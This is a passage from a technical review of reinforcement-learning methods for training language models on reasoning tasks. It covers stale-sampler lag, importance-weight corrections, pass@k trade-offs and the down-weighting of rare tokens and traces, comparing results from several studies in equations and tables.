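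PPO worked with a stale sampler in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments but failed in those of Li and colleagues, who attribute the difference to the policy in the denominator of the ratio. Li and colleagues used the trainer's own policy from just before each batch, so the ratio didn't include the accumulated lag and the clip couldn't limit it. Marek and Ryabinin used the probabilities recorded by the sampler, so the lag did affect their clipping.

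This explanation doesn't cover PPO's failure with a low-precision sampler. Li and colleagues say that the ratio doesn't include engine mismatch, but it does when it is computed from recorded sampler probabilities. PPO may fail there because its one-sided clip doesn't limit large ratios when the advantage is negative.

### The feedback loop of lag

Lag is harder to correct than a fixed engine error because the trainer's own updates produce it. Suppose the stale sampler draws a bad token and a good one with equal probability, with advantages of −1 and +1. At first the trainer matches the sampler, and the average push on the bad token's logit is −0.5. Once the trainer has lowered the bad token's probability to 0.05, exact weights reduce the push to −0.095, because the trainer now rarely picks that token. With centering, the push stays at −0.5 because the sampler still draws the bad token half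 the time, so the trainer keeps moving away from the sampler and the error keeps growing.

Li and colleagues write the distance between the trainer's and the sampler's weights after $k$ steps as $\Delta_k$. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta_{k+1}=(I-\eta M)\,\Delta_k+\eta\,g_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_k$ is the on-policy gradient and $-M\Delta_k$ is the bias that the correction leaves behind. In any direction where $M$ has a negative eigenvalue, the bias enlarges the distance that caused it. With an eigenvalue of −2 and a learning rate of 0.01, that part grows by 2% per step until the sampler receives new weights.

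The model predicts that the distance depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and runs at half the learning rate confirmed this. A lag of 16 or 64 updates is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the updates. This helps explain why LGPO succeeded without weights at 16 updates per batch while the runs here failed quickly. LGPO used AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and Li and colleagues used plain gradient descent with a rate of $10^{-2}$, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. LGPO also had its mask, while the uncorrected runs that failed had neither a mask nor a clip.

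The evidence for the loop's details is weaker. At step 20, the approximation predicted the direction of the bias under centering fairly well, with a cosine of 0.55, but overestimated its size by a factor of more than 100. Using exact weights in the formula reduced that factor to about four but lowered the cosine to 0.28. Most of the agreement came from errors in how often each prefix appears, which token-level weights don't correct.

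### When the weights stop working

On Qwen3-1.7B, importance weights failed with a stale sampler. Accuracy fell from 33.4% before training to 0.5% at the end, and the deviation rose from 1.4 at step 10 to 24 at step 20 and 152 at step 30. The effective sample size, computed here over tokens, fell below half of the batch at step 11. Li and colleagues consider weighting unreliable below that limit. However, they saved this model only every five steps, so the failure may not have begun exactly at step 11.

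These are extreme conditions. In the Gaussian model, per-token weights halve the effective sample size only when the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.83, about forty times the 0.02 used in earlier examples. The loss came sooner than that model would predict from the average lag, because a few tokens had very large ratios.

The proposed remedy, the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), weights and clips each token by its lag ratio and uses centering to counter engine mismatch. It also copies the trainer's weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below one half. The table shows results with a stale sampler after 40 steps, averaged over three runs for the smaller model and taken from one run per method for the larger model.

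| Method | Qwen3-1.7B: deviation | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 33.4 | – | 35.4 |
| On-policy training | 1.0 | 57.6 | 1.0 | 55.3 |
| Importance weights | 115 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 51.0 |
| Score centering | 7.6 | 15.9 | 89 | 51.4 |
| Weights and centering | – | – | 2.9 | 51.8 |
| Weights and refreshed sampler | 2.6 | 36.6 | 5.2 | 50.4 |
| DLC | 0.6 | 51.9 | 3.1 | 49.6 |

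DLC was clearly best on the smaller model, but it needed the sampler to be refreshed. Without refreshing, two of three DLC runs did worse than the untrained model. Their updates had shifted probability towards tokens that the old sampler almost never chose, and no weight can correct for that. The deviation did not show this shift because Li and colleagues measured it on text written by the initial model.

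On the larger model, importance weights alone worked about as well as DLC. Centering reached almost the same accuracy despite a deviation of 89, so a large deviation from on-policy training doesn't always mean a worse model. VCPO, which lowers the learning rate as the effective sample size falls, scored 42.6%.

DLC is also slow. A training step on Qwen3-1.7B took 113 seconds, compared with 53 for importance weights and 50 for on-policy training, which refreshes the sampler after every step. About 19 of the extra seconds came from an unnecessary calculation. Even without them, on-policy training would have been faster in this set-up, where generating responses took only a few seconds. DLC makes more sense for tasks where generation is slow.

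### Conflicting results for M2PO

M2PO, a method from October 2025, handles stale data by limiting the second moment of the importance weights across the whole batch. It masks the tokens that contribute most to the variance until the second moment is within the limit. Li and colleagues used a limit of 0.04, which must refer to the squared *log*-ratio, because the ratio itself averages about 1. According to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, M2PO is meant to avoid both the excessive clipping and the late collapse seen with fixed clipping bands.

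In a single run on Qwen3-8B with a stale sampler, M2PO ended at 0% accuracy. A more realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B, with the sampler receiving new weights after every step and tokens about three versions old on average. M2PO reached 23.8% in this test, capped importance weights 52.9% and DLC 55.9%, compared with 56.8% for on-policy training. Uncorrected training again fell to 0%.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), by contrast, treats M2PO as a strong baseline. In its tests on Qwen3-8B-Base, M2PO averaged 56.9% over seven benchmarks, and the paper's method, MinPRO, beat it by 1.4 points in the more off-policy setting. M2PO did much worse in the other study, possibly because of the optimiser and the size of the updates. That study also ran M2PO only once per setting.

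### Larger models and longer runs

Larger-scale experiments also show that mismatch matters, but they don't settle which correction is best. In the prefix-ratio study, GRPO did poorly under large policy lag at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. The VeXact and score-centering experiments reached 30 billion parameters but examined engine mismatch, not lag. Marek and Ryabinin also cite conflicting reports from other teams. One team found 8-bit sampling stable with token-level weights alone, while Microsoft's AI team saw runs diverge with 16-bit sampling, even though it had tried to minimise the mismatch.

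Marek and Ryabinin suggest that both reports could be right, because a small bias takes more steps to cause a collapse. For the same reason, they used severe mismatch in short runs as a stand-in for mild mismatch in long ones. Their tests with artificial noise in the sampler's weights give some support. Runs with capped importance weights did not fail with the smallest amount of noise, but failed at about step 180 with more and at about step 40 with the most. But the ranking of methods under severe mismatch may not hold under mild mismatch. In *Beyond Precision*, a cap was enough to prevent collapse in a much longer run with ordinary 16-bit sampling.

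Another reason Countdown is a poor guide to long reasoning is that its responses are too short for errors in the preceding text to accumulate much. Token-level weights don't correct those errors, and a reasoning trace can be a hundred times as long as a Countdown response. The case for token-level weights under heavy lag is therefore weakest for long traces, where asynchronous training would save the most time.

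## What is lost when unlikely trajectories are down-weighted?

A trace that the model seldom writes may contain its only solution to a hard question. Down-weighting such traces makes the gradient less noisy, but it can also train the model to repeat what it already does well. The resulting loss of rare solutions barely affects average accuracy, but it becomes visible when the model gets many attempts at each question.

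### Pass@k and the crossover

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If each response to a question is correct with probability $p$, it equals

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 80% and lowers the second to 0.2%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 40%, but average pass@64 falls from 86% to 56%. The first question never needed 64 attempts, and on the second they are no longer enough.

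In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) work out which questions matter for pass@k when $k$ is large. If training multiplies every success rate by 1.2, a question with a success rate of 1 in 512 gains about 7 points of pass@512 but only 0.04 points of pass@1. A question with a success rate of one half gains nothing at pass@512. Training has to raise success rates near $1/k$ to improve pass@k.

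In one test of GRPO on formal theorem proving, the proof checker Lean accepted only valid proofs, so flawed reasoning couldn't earn a reward. After one pass through 9,600 theorems, the model did much better on 200 held-out theorems than it had before training when it was allowed up to 16 attempts at each, but worse than before training when it was allowed several hundred.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same crossover with Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model without expanding what it can do. The fall in pass@64 is weak evidence for this, because on a 30-question test it would amount to solving 19 questions instead of 20.

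A fall in pass@k also doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a question with one correct response in eight already has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Most updates come from such questions. These updates can't raise pass@256, but they can still narrow the range of responses the model produces. Losses on some questions may therefore hide gains on a few others.

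### Why training favours the familiar

Down-weighting adds to a preference that the policy gradient already has. Suppose each trace has its own logit. A common correct trace has probability 50%, a rare correct one has 1%, and 490 different wrong traces have 0.1% each. The expected gradient on a trace's logit is its probability times its advantage, so the common trace gets a push of $0.5\times0.49=0.245$ and the rare one $0.01\times0.49=0.0049$. After a step with a learning rate of 1, the probabilities must again sum to 1:

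| Trace | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 50% | 56% | +12% |
| Rare, correct | 1% | 0.88% | −12% |
| Each wrong trace | 0.1% | 0.088% | −12% |

The rare correct trace loses almost as large a share of its probability as a wrong one. The calculation uses the exact gradient, so sampling noise does not cause this loss. The example probably exaggerates the effect, because real traces share model parameters and reinforcing one solution can make similar ones more likely.

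He et al. observed this pattern and call it *rank bias*. They ranked the responses to each theorem by their probability under the starting model and checked which correct ones GRPO had made more probable. GRPO often raised the probability of the most likely correct responses, but almost never that of the least likely. They suspect that the optimiser causes this bias, because GRPO's clipped objective does not itself favour likely responses, but the example shows that competition for probability could be enough to cause it.

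Penalising a wrong trace, by contrast, moves probability to all the other traces in proportion to what they already have, so the rare correct trace gains along with the common one. This fits results that *CoRPO* (2025) cites from earlier work, in which only penalising wrong responses improved pass@k at every $k$, while only reinforcing correct ones reduced diversity.

### ASPO and the inverted ratio

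In GRPO, every token of a response has the same advantage, so the off-policy ratio is the main thing that makes one token's update larger than another's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that, for correct responses, the ratio gives too little weight to tokens whose probability has fallen since sampling and too much to those whose probability has risen. A token that has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a weight of only 1/9, although it needs the largest increase. A token that has risen from 0.50 to 0.575 gets a weight of 1.15, which raises its probability further and gives it a larger weight next time.

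Their method, Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (ASPO), works in three steps:

1. It applies PPO's clip, unchanged from GRPO.
2. For tokens with positive advantage, it replaces the ratio with its reciprocal. The weights of 1/9 and 1.15 become 9 and 0.87.
3. It caps the very large weights this can create, but keeps those tokens in the update, as CISPO does.

The reciprocal no longer corrects for the mismatch between sampler and trainer, which was the ratio's original purpose. The sampler produces the first token nine times as often as the trainer would, so a weight of 1/9 corrects for this exactly. With a weight of 9, the token's expected contribution to the gradient is 81 times its on-policy value before the cap applies. ASPO therefore deliberately biases training towards tokens that have lost probability, and only experiments can justify that bias.

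In one of these, replacing the ratios of positive-advantage tokens with their average over the response slowed the loss of entropy and improved accuracy. Removing the ratio left final accuracy about the same, as in the LGPO experiments. The table compares GRPO with the full method on AIME 2025, with four updates per batch. Figures are in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | ASPO | Pass@64: untrained | GRPO | ASPO |
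|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.5 | 28.6 | 35.1 | 63.3 | 56.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3 | 35.5 | 40.9 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.1 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.9 | 43.1 | 50.3 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 80.0 |

ASPO's gain in accuracy is more consistent than its gain in pass@64. On AIME 2024, ASPO and GRPO tied on pass@64 for three of the four models. GRPO lowered pass@64 only for the first model in the table, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model. The Qwen3 models started in a mode without extended reasoning, so they may have had more left to learn.

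### A preference for easy questions

So far the competition has been between traces for the same question. Questions also compete with one another for influence on the shared weights. Zhou and colleagues, whose variational method maximises the log-probability of a correct answer, derive how much influence each question gets under other objectives. Let $P$ be the model's accuracy on a question and $\ell(z)$ the chance of a correct answer after trace $z$. With 0/1 rewards, the trace part of the gradient is

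$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]=P\sum_z\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\ell(z)}{P}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x).$$

The fraction is the posterior, the distribution of traces given a correct answer. The sum moves the model towards that posterior, but the factor $P$, the model's accuracy on the question, makes the update smaller on hard questions. GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which changes the factor to $\sqrt{P/(1-P)}$. The new factor is 0.1 at an accuracy of 1%, 1 at 50% and 3 at 90%.

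Zhou and colleagues conclude that both objectives favour easy questions. This is true relative to the log-probability objective, but the factor is only part of the update. On an easy question, the model is already close to the posterior and the pull itself is weak. In the toy model with one logit, the pull is $1-P$, and the whole update comes out as follows:

| Accuracy | Log-probability objective | Expected reward | GRPO |
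|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

Under GRPO, the 10% question and the 90% question get equal updates here. Only the log-probability objective concentrates on the hard one.

Another way to shift effort towards hard questions is to make pass@k itself the objective, one of several families of remedies that *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) lists. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the formulas. If $N_{\text{neg}}$ of $N$ responses are wrong, the average reward over all subsets of size $k$ is

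$$\bar R=1-\binom{N_{\text{neg}}}{k}\Big/\binom Nk,$$

and each correct response gets the advantage $(1-\bar R)/\sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)}$. With eight responses and $k=4$, a lone correct response gets an advantage of 1. If four are correct, each gets only 0.12, where GRPO would give it 1. With five or more correct, every subset of four contains a success and the update stops. This leaves common solutions alone once a question is easy, but within a question it treats a rare correct trace and a common one alike.

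### Raising the weight of rare correct traces

He and colleagues change the ranking within a question. They number the $G$ responses from 0, the most probable, to $G-1$, and multiply the reward of each correct one by

$$1-0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}}{G}.$$

In a group of 32 proofs, the most probable gets a reward of 0.75 if correct, the least probable gets 0.99 if correct, and wrong proofs get 0. If only the least probable proof fails, the mean reward is 0.84, so the update makes the *most* probable correct proof less likely. That fits the small reported loss at pass@1 and pass@2, which came with substantial gains at large $k$. The ranking uses the probability of the whole proof, so it probably also favours longer proofs.

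A second remedy is to take more gradient steps per batch. The common proofs reach the clipping limit first, so the later steps train on the rare ones. The table shows how many training theorems each run proved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Method | Steps per batch | Theorems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 8,008 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 1 | 8,023 |
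| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 2 | 8,065 |

In the last three runs, the penalty for drifting from the original model was also five times as strong. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone kept pass@k from deteriorating but did not improve it much, so the penalty explains part of the difference.

In a larger run, the combined method raised pass@128 on the held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which was trained from the same starting model with GRPO, reached 87.5%. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark, DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher than the combined method, 51.2% to 50.6%. The two models were trained on different data, but GRPO without the unlikeliness reward can evidently raise pass@128 too.

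*SCOPE* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's token probabilities on text the student wrote. SCOPE separates correct traces from wrong ones and reinforces the correct ones without the teacher, weighting each in proportion to its *perplexity*, the inverse of its geometric-mean token probability. Two correct traces with geometric means of 0.9 and 0.6 get weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so the preference for the unlikely trace is mild.

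For wrong traces, SCOPE does the opposite and gives less weight to those that are unlikely under the *teacher*, because a teacher can't usefully correct text it models poorly. When the teacher continued truncated wrong traces, it recovered the right answer up to 19.4 points more often from the traces it assigned the highest probability than from those it assigned the lowest.

Averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

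| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: accuracy | Pass@32 | Qwen3-1.7B-Base: accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.9 | 73.1 | 19.0 | 49.2 |
| GRPO | 49.6 | 71.1 | 26.5 | 50.4 |
| Plain distillation on student text | 52.3 | 73.1 | 30.6 | 55.9 |
| SCOPE | 55.2 | 75.0 | 32.5 | 58.6 |

SCOPE improved pass@32 by two to three points over plain distillation. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from favouring unlikely correct traces, because SCOPE also changes which traces the teacher supervises and how strongly.

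Weights act only on traces that the model samples, and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) stresses that the model fails to sample the rarest correct traces even with many attempts per question. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) address this in *RL-PLUS* by adding solutions from an external dataset. They multiply the advantage of each external token by $(1-\pi_\theta)^\gamma$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the trainer's probability for that token. With $\gamma=1$, a token with probability 0.9 gets a factor of 0.1, and one with probability 0.1 gets a factor of 0.9. They also drop clipping, since it would zero the gradient from many of these tokens.

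On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL-PLUS averaged 53.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. Removing the extra weight on unlikely tokens reduced this to 50.9%, and GRPO without external data scored 45.5%. The external data therefore contributed more than the weighting did. GRPO's pass@k advantage over the untrained model shrank as $k$ grew and sometimes reversed, while RL-PLUS stayed ahead of both.

### Rare tokens as signal and as noise

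The best argument for down-weighting is about single tokens. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that, under mild assumptions, the gradient of a token with probability $\pi$ has a size roughly proportional to $1-\pi$. A token with probability 0.1 therefore has a gradient about nine times as large as that of a token with probability 0.9.

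Because all tokens share the model's parameters, the large gradients from unlikely tokens disturb the probabilities of other tokens. When Yang and colleagues updated only tokens with probability below 0.25, the probabilities of the most likely tokens changed more than when they updated those likely tokens directly. In an ordinary GRPO step, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with positive advantage and probability above 0.75 became more probable, so the update did no better than chance on them.

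One remedy multiplies each advantage by $\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)$. Another updates the low-probability tokens first and then the high-probability ones, so the second update can repair damage from the first. Training collapsed when this order was reversed.

On mathematics, the first remedy raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 39.0% to 40.0% on one training set and from 39.8% to 41.1% on another. Pass@16 on AIME 2024 also rose, from 28.9% to 35.6% on the first and from 32.2% to 33.3% on the second. So down-weighting rare tokens doesn't have to reduce pass@k, though the larger gain is only two questions. The down-weighting was also mild, since even the rarest token keeps 90% of its weight with $\alpha=0.1$.

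*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of rare token. Some, such as "wait" and "perhaps", can open a new line of reasoning, but GRPO gradually suppresses their use when the model is uncertain. Others are irrelevant, such as "cost" in the middle of an algebraic step. The useful tokens have a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones, so a probability threshold can roughly separate them.

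The Lp-Reg method discards tokens with less than 2% of the probability of the most likely next token. If that token has probability 0.9, the threshold is 0.018, so the method keeps "wait" at 0.03 and discards "cost" at 0.0001. A penalty then discourages updates that would eliminate the remaining tokens. The penalty applies only when the sampled token passed the threshold, was among roughly the least probable 1% in the batch, and had a negative advantage.

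With one update per batch, Lp-Reg raised Qwen3-14B-Base's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 60.2%, compared with 57.4% for GRPO and 50.4% for a bonus rewarding randomness in general. Training with Lp-Reg collapsed without its noise threshold. These results show that protecting some rare tokens helps learning, but they are accuracies from the best point in each training run and don't measure pass@k.

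Studies from 2026 suggest that both teams are partly right:

- *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) confirms that improbable tokens account for most of the gradient, but finds that leaving them out of training makes the model worse. Yang and colleagues found that leaving out the *probable* tokens does too.
- *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* traces the disagreement partly to policy lag. Improbable tokens dominate the gradient when training is nearly on-policy. With more lag, the clip removes many of them and probable tokens dominate.
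- *Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds that training seldom promotes a token that the original model considered very unlikely. Raising the clip's upper limit makes this more common.

Probability alone may also be the wrong criterion. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) compares a token's log-probability with the average at its position. A token with probability 0.1 is surprising if the only alternative has probability 0.9, but not if there are ten equally likely choices.

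### Which kind of unlikely?

These results concern five different quantities:

| Evidence | What is unlikely |
|---|---|
| Unlikeliness reward, SCOPE's correct traces | A whole correct response, under the model that wrote it |
| RL-PLUS | A token in someone else's solution, under the trainer |
| Advantage reweighting, Lp-Reg | A token in the model's own response |
| ASPO | A token that has become less probable since sampling |
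| Weighting by accuracy | Any correct answer to the question |

CoT-Flow's soft gate uses a different quantity, the likelihood of the reference answer given a single trace. A rare trace that makes the reference answer 95% likely passes the gate easily, so evidence that rare correct traces are valuable doesn't count against the gate. But the gate doesn't protect these traces, which still appear rarely and can still lose probability to common ones.

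The evidence on caps and masks is also indirect. An off-policy ratio can be extreme for a common token and close to 1 for a rare one. However, fixed limits mainly affect uncertain choices, where a new line of reasoning could begin. LGPO's mask avoids that risk because it removes *likely* responses. Developers would have to measure pass@k with and without a cap or mask to find out whether it reduces diversity, but most comparisons report only average accuracy.
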